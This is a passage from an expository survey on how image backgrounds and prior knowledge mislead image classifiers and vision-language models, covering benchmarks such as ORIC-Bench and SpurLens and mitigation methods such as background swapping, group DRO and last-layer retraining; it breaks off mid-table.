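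To test whether the transformer was classifying the background, Shi and colleagues covered patches of the original picture and ran the network again. Covering the half of the patches most similar to the summary barely changed accuracy, and in some cases slightly improved it. When they covered 70% of the patches, starting with the least similar, accuracy fell by as much as 60%. The background patches had ended up holding information about the object, but the network didn't need their pixels. The experiment doesn't show how much a misleading background would matter, because it used ordinary photographs, in which object and background usually agree.

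Shi and colleagues argue that training encourages this spread because each picture has only one label and any patch can exchange information with any other. When they limited attention to small windows in a smaller transformer, the most similar patch fell on the object 59.8% of the time, up from 50.1%, but accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%. The exchange that carries information into the wrong patches therefore also helps the network classify.

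Information also flows from the background to the object. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) measured this in LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL3.5, two models that answer questions about pictures. For each of 2,392 objects in photographs of places such as kitchens and coasts, they replaced everything except the object with grey. They then compared the vectors before and after for patches that lay entirely on the object. The pixels in those patches hadn't changed, so any difference in their vectors must have come from the surroundings.

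The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average across layers was 0.57 for LLaVA and 0.68 for InternVL, so removing the background changed the object's representation considerably in both models.

A larger change in a model's vectors did not mean that the background was more useful to it. With the background removed, LLaVA's accuracy at choosing the object's name from a list rose from 62% to 71%, while InternVL's fell from 91% to 76%, even though InternVL's vectors had changed less. Removing the background also removed other objects the question might have been about, which may have helped LLaVA. Within each model, objects whose vectors changed less were more likely to be named correctly, even after Vilas and colleagues allowed for the objects' size. This correlation may not be causal, because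 a distinctive object might be both easy to name and less affected by its surroundings.

### Leakage between parts of one object

Information can spread between parts of an object in the same way. If the task is to judge the colour of a bird's beak, the beak is the object and the wing is part of the context. A model might appear to use the beak while getting its answer from the wing.

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested this by training simple classifiers to predict features of one part from the vectors of that part or of another. They extracted the vectors in two ways. In late masking, the network processes the whole picture before the researchers select the patches for one part. In early masking, they block attention between parts in every layer, so the vectors for the head, for example, contain no information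 from the wing.

The part specificity score is the quality of the predictions from the right part minus the quality from the wrong parts. It can be low without any leakage, because birds with black heads may usually have black wings, but early masking shows what the score would be if only such real correlations lowered it. For DINOv3, a network trained without labels, the score on birds was 0.019 with late masking and 0.070 with early masking. On photographs of faces, the scores were 0.036 and 0.266. The gap was large in every network tested on faces but sometimes small on birds, where one network scored 0.033 with late masking and 0.040 with early masking.

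This mixing of information undermines a common way of explaining decisions. Some models use an attention map to select one part of the object and base a prediction on that part's vectors. Even if the map covers a bird's beak exactly, the evidence may not have come from the beak if those vectors already contain information from the wing.

The team found a similar problem in chest X-rays. They divided each image into parts and checked whether the part that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped at all with the area radiologists had marked for it. For RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, the two overlapped 53% of the time with late masking and 62% with early masking. Even with early masking, which blocks leakage, the most predictive part missed the marked area entirely 38% of the time, so leakage explains only some of the mismatch.

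### Classifiers built on image generators

A diffusion classifier also combines evidence from the whole picture, though it has no summary vector of this kind. It adds random noise to a compressed version of the picture and predicts that noise once for each possible caption, such as "a cow" or "a camel". It chooses the caption whose prediction has the smallest total error over the whole picture.

A large background can therefore outweigh a small object. Suppose a cow fills 20% of a picture, and the caption "cow" lowers the error there by 0.05 per pixel compared with "camel". On the sand that fills the other 80%, "camel" lowers the error by only 0.02 per pixel. Averaged over the picture, the advantage for "cow" is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 and the advantage for "camel" is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, so the classifier chooses "camel".

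*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* reports that a diffusion classifier lost more accuracy than OpenCLIP when backgrounds changed, and attributes the difference to this total over the whole picture. The difference is smaller than the paper's text suggests, because its results table shows that OpenCLIP lost 5.5 points for changed colours and 7.4 for changed textures, rather than about 2.

Maps of the error partly support this explanation, since the error was larger on the background than on the object at every noise level. They don't show that the background decided the answer, because error that is the same for every caption cancels out. A test on pictures of several objects gives stronger evidence. The classifier had to reject a caption that misnamed one object. It succeeded 95.3% of the time when the misnamed object was the largest in the picture, but only 58.5% when it was a smaller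 one and the largest was named correctly. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell less, from 99.7% to 76.8%. Word order in the captions also differed between the two cases, but a further analysis suggested that size was the main cause.

Other experiments show that image generators don't always make classifiers more dependent on backgrounds. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained a diffusion classifier from scratch on Waterbirds, the pictures of birds pasted onto land and water. Its worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary classifier also trained from scratch. The diffusion model was much larger, but larger ordinary networks did no better than small ones.

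Li and colleagues explain the result by what each model has to learn. After an ordinary classifier has learned the background shortcut, it learns little more from most pictures. A generator has to predict the whole picture, including the bird, so it keeps learning from every example. In a simplified model with artificial data, however, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one when the object's own feature was noisy.

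The diffusion classifier that did worse than OpenCLIP used Stable Diffusion, a ready-made image generator, with no training for the task, whereas Li and colleagues trained both of their classifiers on the same labelled birds. Adding up the error over the whole picture lets the background influence a classifier, but how much also depends on what the model learned about the object.

### What attribution maps can and cannot show

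An attribution map scores each pixel by its estimated contribution to the answer and is usually displayed as a heat map over the picture. In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) applied several methods of making these maps to the ImageNet-9 pictures, which place the same objects on different backgrounds. They then calculated how much of the total attribution fell on the context.

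The maps reflected some real differences between models. With one method, the context received more than 60% of the attribution in a ResNet-50 trained only on the nine classes of ImageNet-9, and less than 40% in one trained on all of ImageNet. The background gap is also larger for networks trained only on the nine classes. The context's share was about 20% higher in misclassified pictures than in correctly classified ones, although that doesn't show that the context caused the errors.

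The size of the background's share of the attribution is harder to interpret. When the background was plain black, more than 30% of the attribution still fell on it, and random noise gave similar results. Some of this may occur because the maps are coarse, which can spread attribution across the object's edge. A share of 30% therefore doesn't by itself show that the model used information from the scene.

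Adhikari and colleagues also found that the share changed little between backgrounds in the correctly classified pictures, and concluded that the maps have trouble identifying irrelevant context. But the model classified these pictures correctly on every background, so the background may have had little effect on its answers. The maps failed more clearly on object size, giving the context about the same share for objects that filled less than 20% of the picture as for those that filled 30% to 50%. Yet when Fatima and colleagues measured accuracy directly, a random background reduced it much more for small objects than for large ones.

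Maps built from a transformer's late patch vectors can also mislead, because a patch's position no longer shows where its information came from. A map could highlight the cow when the evidence came from the grass, or the reverse. To find out which pixels mattered, a researcher has to hide or replace pixels before the first block, while each patch still contains only its own part of the image.

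## Vision-language models and objects that do not fit the scene

An object's surroundings can also mislead vision-language models that answer questions in words. A typical model has three parts. A vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the picture into a list of vectors. A smaller network, the projector, converts these into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then predicts the answer from the converted vectors and the question. Developers train the language model on far more text than pictures, so it applies general knowledge, such as what kitchens contain and how many legs a horse has, to every picture.

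*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes how a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about whether an object is present. The model combines evidence from the part of the picture where the object would be with an expectation from the rest of the scene. Suppose 90% of pictures of baseball fields contain a ball, and one picture has a pale smudge that is equally likely with or without a ball. The probability of a ball stays at 90%, so the model answers "yes" because of the scene alone. Suppose instead that something in an office picture looks like a train, and that this appearance is 50 times as likely if a train is present. If only one office picture in 1,000 contains a train, the odds of a train are 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%, and the model answers "no".

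These answers are right for most pictures, but they fail when there is contextual incongruity, a mismatch between a scene and its contents. The model then either reports an expected object that is absent, which researchers call object hallucination, or misses an unexpected one that is present. GPT-5 reported a sports ball on a baseball field that had none, and missed a prominent train in an office. As in the cow and camel example, strong enough evidence from the object should outweigh a misleading scene, so a model that misses a clearly visible object either got too little evidence from the object or gave the scene too much weight.

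### The ORIC tests

Li and colleagues began with a small experiment based on POPE, a widely used set of yes-or-no questions about which objects appear in COCO photographs. They took 25 questions with the answer "yes" and 25 with the answer "no", and changed the object in each question without changing the photograph or the answer. For a baseball picture, they replaced a question about a bat with one about a vehicle, which was also in the picture. For a rural picture with a cow, they replaced a question about a truck with one about a sheep, neither of which was in the picture.

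The score was macro F1, which takes account of both misses and false alarms and averages the results for the two answers. A perfect model scores 100, and random guessing scores about 50. Four models scored 96 to 100 on the original questions and 58 to 61 on the changed ones. (Two of the lower scores exceed the model's accuracy, which is arithmetically impossible, but the accuracies were also only 56% to 60%.)

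The objects asked about changed even though the photographs stayed the same. A vehicle behind a baseball field may be much harder to see than the bat, and a cow looks more like a sheep than like a truck, so some of the errors may have come from poor visibility or from confusing similar animals. CLIP did score the new present objects as worse matches for their pictures than the original ones, and the new absent objects as better matches. But CLIP scored the whole picture, so an object could get a low score because it was small, not only because it was unexpected.

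The researchers then automated the choice of objects, using a different method for each error:

- **Present but unexpected.** They divided the labelled objects in a photograph into a larger half and a smaller half by area. GPT-5 received the names of the larger objects, without the picture, and judged whether each smaller object was likely to be there. Objects that it rejected became questions with the answer "yes". In one case these were an apple, a banana and an orange.
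- **Absent but plausible.** CLIP found the most similar other photograph and scored how well it matched a sentence naming each absent object. The objects with the highest scores became questions with the answer "no". In one case these were an oven, a microwave and a spoon.

The resulting test, ORIC-Bench, has 1,000 questions of each kind. The team checked 300 questions by hand and found errors in 2% of them. The table shows how the four models from the small experiment did on ORIC-Bench and on the full POPE test.

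| | POPE, macro F1 | ORIC-Bench, macro F1 | Present objects recognised (ORIC-Bench, %) | Absent objects rejected (ORIC-Bench, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.03 | 79.55 | 74.6 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5 | 88.56 | 78.61 | 70.9 | 88.6 |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.68 | 76.87 | 71.6 | 82.4 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 87.00 | 74.83 | 81.7 | 68.8 |

The scores fall by 8 to 12 points, far less than in the small experiment. That experiment exaggerated the effect because its original questions were easier than POPE as a whole and its replacements were harder than the questions in ORIC-Bench. Models also differ in which of the two errors they make more often. GPT-5 missed 29% of the unexpected objects and reported 11% of the absent ones. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, an object detector that takes names as input, missed only 8% but reported 45% of the absent ones.

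ORIC-Bench chooses from the smaller half of the objects, so small objects, which are harder to see, make up 45% of its present objects, compared with 28% in POPE. But GPT-5 also did worse on ORIC-Bench within each size group. It recognised 68% of small objects in ORIC-Bench and 78% in POPE, and 84% of large objects in ORIC-Bench and 94% in POPE. When the team replaced the chosen objects with random ones, GPT-5 recognised 81.5% of the present objects, compared with 71.9% of the unexpected ones, and rejected 96.1% of the absent objects, compared with 84.5% of the plausible ones. An effect of roughly 10 points for each type of error is better supported than the drop of about 40 points in the small experiment.

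Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions of the same kind, made from other photographs. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and each response earned one point for a correct answer and one for the required format. Training made the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. Macro F1 on ORIC-Bench rose from 79.55 to 82.79. Most of the gain came from absent objects, which the model correctly rejected 89.8% of the time, up from 84.7%. Its recognition of unexpected objects rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%. The model also improved from 87.5 to 90.5 on AMBER, which asks about objects, their properties and their relations, but barely changed on HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions. These results compare the trained model with the untrained one, so some of the gain may come from practice with yes-or-no questions in general.

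These results date from 2025, and the models' developers have since released newer ones. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on somewhat newer models. It used an image generator to create 124 scenes with an unexpected object in each and to remove an expected object from each. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered about 85% of the questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash 89%. In most of the questions, the user first expressed a belief about the object, from "I suspect" to "I am certain", so the errors also reflect how easily a user's stated belief changes the models' answers.

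When the question did not include such a statement, most models missed the unexpected object less often if the picture was cropped around it. They had apparently overlooked the object in the full scene, although cropping also makes the object larger. GPT-5.2 still missed an average of 12.5% of the objects in the cropped pictures.

### Searching for misleading cues

ORIC-Bench doesn't identify which part of a scene caused an error. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, automated the search for such cues. For each kind of object, GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road with a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks photographs by how confidently it finds each cue. The researchers ask the model under test about the object in the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking. The cue's effect on recognition is

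P("yes" | object and cue present) − P("yes" | object present, cue absent).

For hallucination, they make the same comparison in photographs without the object. They then keep the cue with the largest effect.

On COCO photographs, averaged across object types, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects when the strongest contextual cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. It reported objects that were not there in 11.2% of photographs with the cue and 1.4% of those without it. The newer Qwen3.5-9B recognised 96.9% of objects with the cue and 86.4% without it, and reported objects that were not there in 6.8% of photographs with the cue and 0.3% of those without it. Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as warehouses.

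Selecting the largest of many measured effects tends to overstate its size, though a comparison with random rankings suggested that the effects weren't just chance. A bigger problem is that the photographs differ in more than the cue. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or partly hidden, as with the animals on uncommon backgrounds in CounterAnimal.

Hosseini and colleagues came closer to isolating the surroundings by deleting the patches that showed the object before the encoder processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO pictures with the strongest cue, 15.1% of those without it, and 5.5% of completely black pictures. The shape of the deleted area may have revealed the object in some cases, but that wouldn't explain why the cue more than doubled the rate.

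Simple classifiers trained on the vision encoder's output, without a language model, also recognised objects about 6 percentage points less often when the cue was absent, much like the full Qwen2-VL model on the same photographs. Some of the dependence on context therefore seems to arise before the language model receives the picture.

### Working backwards from real errors

Searching from a list of likely cues can miss cues that nobody would think to list. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with errors instead. GPT-4o answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures incorrectly. The researchers asked GPT-4o which of these errors a spurious feature might explain, then reviewed its suggestions by hand and kept 194 cases. In one example, an umbrella might lead a model to call the weather rainy despite visible sunlight.

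To test each explanation, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a case if the feature lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 percentage points. This left 124 cases, each with the original picture and the ten generated pictures that contained the feature.

Fifteen models answered 15% to 38% of the questions about the original pictures correctly, compared with 41% for random guessing. These low scores are less surprising given that the researchers chose pictures that GPT-4o got wrong, and other models often make the same errors. On the generated pictures, the models' accuracy was 23% to 51%, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. But the ordinary questions were about other things, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the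 features alone. The 30-point rule doesn't measure it precisely either, because with three models and ten pictures per group, chance could change the results considerably.

Some of the cases involve context leakage, such as judging that a person is wet because there is a lake nearby, or is skiing because they are walking with ski poles. Others come from the object's own appearance, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person or a scarf for a stuffed toy.

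The team also tested whether training on some of these correlations helps with others. They set aside about a fifth of the cases for testing and trained two models on most of the rest. The table shows accuracy in percent on the original pictures from the unseen cases and on ordinary questions.

| Training pictures | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen cases | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen cases | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions |
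|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Original pictures | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated pictures | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Training on the generated pictures nearly doubled Llama's accuracy on unseen cases and more than doubled Qwen's, but it lowered their accuracy on ordinary questions by 17 and 14 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to look at the whole scene instead of relying on shortcuts, which they had needed for ordinary questions. The models could also have learned to avoid the obvious answer, because the answer that the picture most strongly suggested was wrong in every training case. This rule would also raise accuracy on unseen cases and lower it on ordinary questions. Adding ordinary questions to the training makes the rule less useful,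 and the mixed training did reduce both the gain and the loss.

### Knowledge about the object's category

A model may answer that a horse has four legs when the picture shows five. The expectation of four legs comes from what the model has learned about horses rather than from the scene, so the error could occur on a blank background. The error is related to context leakage because, if the question is about the visible legs, the rest of the horse is context. But changing the scene wouldn't correct it.

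Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, measured such errors with pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. The alterations included removing expected parts, changing the number of parts and rearranging logos. GPT-5 answered 78.3% of questions about the ordinary pictures correctly, but only 46.7% of those about the altered ones. In 51.3% of its answers about the altered pictures, it described what is usually true. The test was deliberately hard because the prompts mentioned the usual fact before asking the question. Showing GPT-5 a crop of the altered part raised its accuracy by 4.5 points, but neither cropping nor zooming improved average accuracy for five of the six open models.

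Either the vision encoder loses the unusual detail or the language model receives it and doesn't use it. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which happens by redrawing altered pictures from the vectors in the language model's last layer. They trained the redrawing network only on unaltered photographs, so an extra leg was unlikely to come from the network itself. The three models they tested almost never counted the altered animals' legs correctly, but two people who checked the redrawn pictures found the altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of them.

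The information about the legs had therefore reached the last layer. However, a separately trained network had to extract it, so the model itself may not have been able to count from it easily. The finding also concerns coarse features of easily visible animals. A small, unexpected object in a cluttered room may be lost earlier, which would explain why cropping helped in *DO-Bench*.

Models also make the opposite error. When the researchers showed a model a watermelon with a red rind and told it to ignore the picture, it still answered that the rind is red. They used 3,049 altered pictures to test whether models could follow or ignore the picture as instructed. A model got credit only if it preferred the right answer under both instructions, so one that disregarded the instructions would score zero. Six models averaged 14.7%.

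Fine-tuning on one of the five kinds of question raised the average to 52.7%. The researchers also found that they could change how much the original models relied on the picture by adjusting a single direction in their internal vectors. If h is the vector from which the model will produce its answer and u is the chosen direction, with length 1, the adjusted vector is

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu.

This sets the component of h along u to a constant c and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The value of c determines whether the model relies more on the picture or on its general knowledge. With no instruction in the prompt, this change raised the average score to 37.7%, while the same change along a random direction lowered it to 5.9%. The models were therefore better able to switch between the picture and their general knowledge than their responses to instructions showed.

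### Correction by examples

Showing a model solved examples can also make it rely more on the picture. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put up to 32 pictures with questions and correct answers in the prompt before the test question. For a peacock with three legs, the examples might show a dog with five legs and a parrot with two. The questions covered counting, colour, shape, the direction an object faced and its position relative to another object.

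With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model improved by 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. A smaller version, with 32 billion parameters, gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. This suggests that the examples taught these two models more than the answer format, which should have raised accuracy equally on both kinds of picture. The smallest versions had smaller gains that were less concentrated on altered pictures.

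The examples also mixed ordinary and altered pictures, so the models may have learned that altered pictures were common in this test. Adjusting their answers for this is reasonable, but it doesn't mean they saw the pictures better. The adjustment would also explain why the two larger models became 6 to 7 points worse at counting the legs of ordinary animals.

Other measurements suggest that the examples changed which parts of the picture influenced the answer. With examples, the models attended less to patches whose vectors indicated the animal's category, such as "peacock", and more to patches that indicated legs. Without any examples, blocking the category patches raised Gemma-4 31B's accuracy on counting questions from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of random patches helped less, so information about the category had contributed to the errors.

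Including examples in the prompt did not fix poor counting. On plain pictures of 8 to 16 shapes, with no animal to bias the answer, examples raised accuracy for some counts and lowered it for others. The method also needs suitable examples for each task, and long prompts with many pictures are slow and costly.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models don't consistently make fewer of these errors. On the questions from Wang, Chen and colleagues, InternVL2.5 scored 69.9% with 8 billion parameters, 68.2% with 38 billion and 72.8% with 78 billion. The 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 did better than the 11-billion version on the ordinary questions that Yang and colleagues used, but worse on their generated pictures with misleading features (38.1% against 42.6%). In Sun and colleagues' tests with altered pictures, Qwen3-VL scored 31.6% with 8 billion parameters and 40.3%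 with 32 billion, while Gemma 3 scored 39.7% with 12 billion and 30.5% with 27 billion.

Increasing a model's size may improve its use of text more than its use of pictures. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues also replaced each altered picture with a sentence describing the same unusual fact. Models followed the sentence in 73.9% of cases when told to, but followed the picture in only 45.7%. When told to ignore the sentence or picture, they succeeded about 69% of the time with either one. The advantage of text across both instructions grew with model size in all three model families, in one family from 18 to 56 points. However, the text task was always easier because the sentence stated the fact outright, and the growing gap doesn't mean that larger models used pictures less well.

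Reasoning before answering has helped somewhat in some tests but not in others. It lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on ORIC-Bench from 79.55 to 78.46. On the generated pictures in the SpuriVerse test, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did best, with 50.0% and 51.5%, compared with 47.0% for GPT-4o. Both still scored more than 30 points below their accuracy on ordinary questions.

Warning a model about misleading features can help more than asking it to reason step by step. The warning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on those pictures from 42.9% to 58.1%, while step-by-step reasoning raised it to 48.4%. But when Hosseini and colleagues told three models which cue was strongest for each object, recognition still fell by about 7 to 10 points when the cue was absent. Telling the models to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds made all three report absent objects more often when the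 cue was present, with LLaVA's rate rising from 12.5% to 24.6%.

The newest models in these comparisons, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, now have successors that may make fewer errors, but the problem still appears in recent tests. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), a November benchmark of bias towards commonsense answers, most models were right about an object's colour only around 30% of the time.

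## Methods for reducing dependence on the background

Developers can make a model depend less on backgrounds by changing its training pictures, loss or design, or by adjusting the model after training. All of these methods need information that ordinary labelled pictures don't contain. Alavi (2026) points out in *Peel, Don't Whack* that two causal processes can produce identical training data but differ in which feature stays linked to the label outside that data. Someone therefore has to supply the information, for example by outlining objects, labelling backgrounds or collecting some pictures in which the background doesn't predict the label.

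### New backgrounds for the training pictures

A network gains nothing from the background if every class appears equally often on every kind of background. Training on ImageNet-9's randomised backgrounds uses this idea, and Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, found a way to apply it with little manual work. They tested their method, AutoBackSwap, on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water. It has four steps:

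1. One person divided 287 training pictures into 16 by 16 squares and marked the squares that contained part of the bird. This took a little over four hours.
2. A small network learned from these examples to find the bird, then processed the whole training set. It produced two masks for each picture. The stricter one cuts out the bird with as little of the old background as possible. The more generous one erases the bird, so that no part of it stays behind in the background.
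3. An image-filling program painted over the hole where the bird had been.
4. During training, the program resized, rotated and shifted each bird at random and pasted it onto a randomly chosen background. The classifier learned from these new pictures with the usual loss.

For every bird, the program takes half of the backgrounds from pictures of waterbirds and half from pictures of landbirds. About 95% of waterbird pictures show water and 95% of landbird pictures show land, so each kind of bird appears on water about half the time, without anyone having to label the backgrounds.

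With a ResNet-50, AutoBackSwap reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.0%, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training. Roder and Schweighofer then removed the 240 training pictures in which the bird and background don't match. Worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4% with ordinary training but only to 92.2% with AutoBackSwap, because AutoBackSwap creates its own mismatched pictures.

The quality of the filling matters little, since using the average colour of the remaining background lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Mistakes in the masks matter more, mainly when the mask is too small. Accuracy dropped sharply when the labels marked only squares that the bird filled completely, but only slightly when they marked every square it touched. A mask that is too small probably leaves pieces of the bird in the background, so parts of a waterbird appear behind a landbird.

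Waterbirds is a favourable test, since its pictures are also cut-outs pasted onto backgrounds. When Xiao and colleagues trained on pasted objects and tested on unmodified photographs, accuracy dropped considerably, mostly because of the pasting. Roder and Schweighofer also used Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in which the backgrounds change between training and testing. AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 72.5% in the version where ordinary training did worst, but made no real difference in the one where it did best (88.9% against 89.1%). The method can't help with misleading features on the object itself, and its developers warn that implausible combinations of object and scene could cause unexpected failures in safety-critical uses.

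### Changing what training rewards

Instead of editing the pictures, developers can change the quantity that training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y), summed over the pictures in group g.

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, ℓ is the loss on one picture, g is a combination of label and background, and n_g is the number of training pictures with that combination.

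In the cow and camel example, ordinary training produces the classifier that uses both shape and ground. Its average loss is about 1.54 for cows on sand and camels on grass, while a classifier that uses only shape has a loss of 0.33 in every group. Group DRO produces the shape classifier, since no other use of these two features gives a lower worst-group loss.

The training procedure keeps a weight for each group. Each time it processes a picture, it multiplies the weight of that picture's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the picture's loss, then rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. Each picture's effect on the network is proportional to its group's weight, so training concentrates on whichever group the network is currently classifying badly.

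Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst-performing group, has little effect on a network that can memorise its training set. Once the loss is close to zero on every picture, it is also close to zero in every group, so minimising the worst group's loss is little different from minimising the average. Sagawa and colleagues found that, with standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% but left it at 41.1% on hair colour in the celebrity photographs. It did much better when they prevented memorisation, reaching 84.6% on Waterbirds with a strong penalty on large weights and 86.0% with early stopping, though both restrictions had made ordinary training worse. After a wider search for good settings, group DRO reached 91.4%, compared with 88.0% for the simpler method of showing the network each group equally often.

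Group DRO needs a background label for every training picture. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used a model's mistakes instead. They train a network in the ordinary way but stop early, while it still relies on the easy shortcut, and collect the set E of training pictures that it misclassifies. They then train a second network to minimise

λ Σ ℓ(pictures in E) + Σ ℓ(all other pictures),

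where λ is greater than 1. In effect, the second network sees each picture in E λ times as often as the others.

On Waterbirds, the error set E used by Just Train Twice contained 49 of the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land (87.5%). These pictures made up 19.1% of E but only 1.2% of the training set. Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. When Liu and colleagues replaced each picture in E with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only to 86.0%. The method therefore seems to work mainly by changing the proportions of the groups, as a developer could do directly with group labels, and the particular pictures in E hardly matter.

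The method still needs some group labels to choose λ and when to stop training the first network. Liu and colleagues chose both by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set with labelled backgrounds. When they used average accuracy instead, the method's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. But the validation set could be small. With 119 labelled pictures, worst-group accuracy was still 86.9%, though it dropped to 76.0% with half as many.

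Whether Just Train Twice or group DRO scores higher also depends on the dataset. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) lists later results for Spawrious, where Just Train Twice scored 90.2%, group DRO 80.6% and ordinary training 77.5%.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that performs badly on unusual backgrounds may still have learned the features it needs to recognise the object. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the usual test pictures but 93.7% when the same birds appeared on plain grey. A network trained only on birds on grey did slightly better, at 95.5%. When every training bird appeared on its typical background, ordinary training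 gave 38.4% on the usual pictures and 94% on grey.

Kirichenko and colleagues keep the trained network and replace only its last layer, which turns features into scores for the labels. They fit the new layer by logistic regression on a small set of held-out pictures in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. Each background is then equally likely with either kind of bird, so the best weight for it is zero. This can work because the network's logit for a whole picture is close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and the background alone. Refitting on the original training pictures works less well, probably because the network has already memorised the ones that show a bird on an unusual background.

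The success of this method suggests that on Waterbirds the main fault is how the network weights its features. The experiment with handwritten digits and a bright pixel supports the same conclusion. Training on ImageNet may have already taught the network the bird features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half showed an easy digit, and the bottom half showed something harder that always matched the label. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the pictures, logistic regression could recover the harder feature well. When the digit always matched, recovery still worked if the bottom half showed other digits or clothing, but not if it showed photographs of cars and trucks. A simple enough shortcut with no exceptions can therefore keep a network from learning the core feature. Some errors also remained after Achara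 and colleagues removed the background in their segmentation tests, so reweighting features may not repair every network.

Roder and Schweighofer reran several of these methods on Waterbirds, using the same settings where possible. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with and without the 240 exceptions in the training data.

| | ResNet-50, exceptions | ResNet-50, no exceptions | Vision transformer, exceptions | Vision transformer, no exceptions |
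|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 | 63.1 | 21.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 | 80.7 | 20.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7 | 15.1 | 87.7 | 20.9 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.8 |

Group DRO scored 82.2% here, below its original 91.4%. Sagawa and colleagues had stopped training when worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest, while Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary accuracy, which a developer can measure without labelling backgrounds. The lower figure is a better guide for developers who have no background labels for validation.

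When the training set contained no exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, group DRO and last-layer retraining did no better than ordinary training. Group DRO can't raise the weight of a group with no pictures, and last-layer retraining needs a balanced set, which wasn't available. The network had probably still learned to recognise the birds, as it had in the test on grey backgrounds. A developer who could photograph a few waterbirds on land after training might therefore be able to correct the network by refitting its last layer.

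### Judging the object and the scene separately

The methods so far try to make a classifier ignore the background, even when it would help. Janouskova and colleagues instead let the classifier judge the object and the whole picture separately, then choose between the two answers. An object detector first proposes boxes that may contain an object, each with a score w for how much it looks like an object of any kind. The classifier labels the contents of each box with a confidence p, and the method keeps the box with the highest w × p. It also labels the whole picture, with a confidence p_F. If w₁ is the highest object score in the picture, the final answer comes from the box when

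w × p > w₁ × p_F,

and from the whole picture otherwise.

If the chosen box also has the highest object score, the method compares CLIP's answers for the crop and the whole picture and uses the more confident one. In one of the paper's examples, CLIP labelled the cropped object "plug" with 46% confidence and the whole picture "car" with 80%, so the method correctly chose "car". In another, CLIP labelled the crop "apple" with 99% confidence and the whole picture "tennis ball" with 89%, so the method correctly chose "apple".

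Janouskova and colleagues tested this on pictures where the background should help and others where it should mislead. Hard ImageNet contains ImageNet classes with especially strong links between object and background, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, without additional training.

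| | Whole picture | Centre of the picture | Object box | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.9 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
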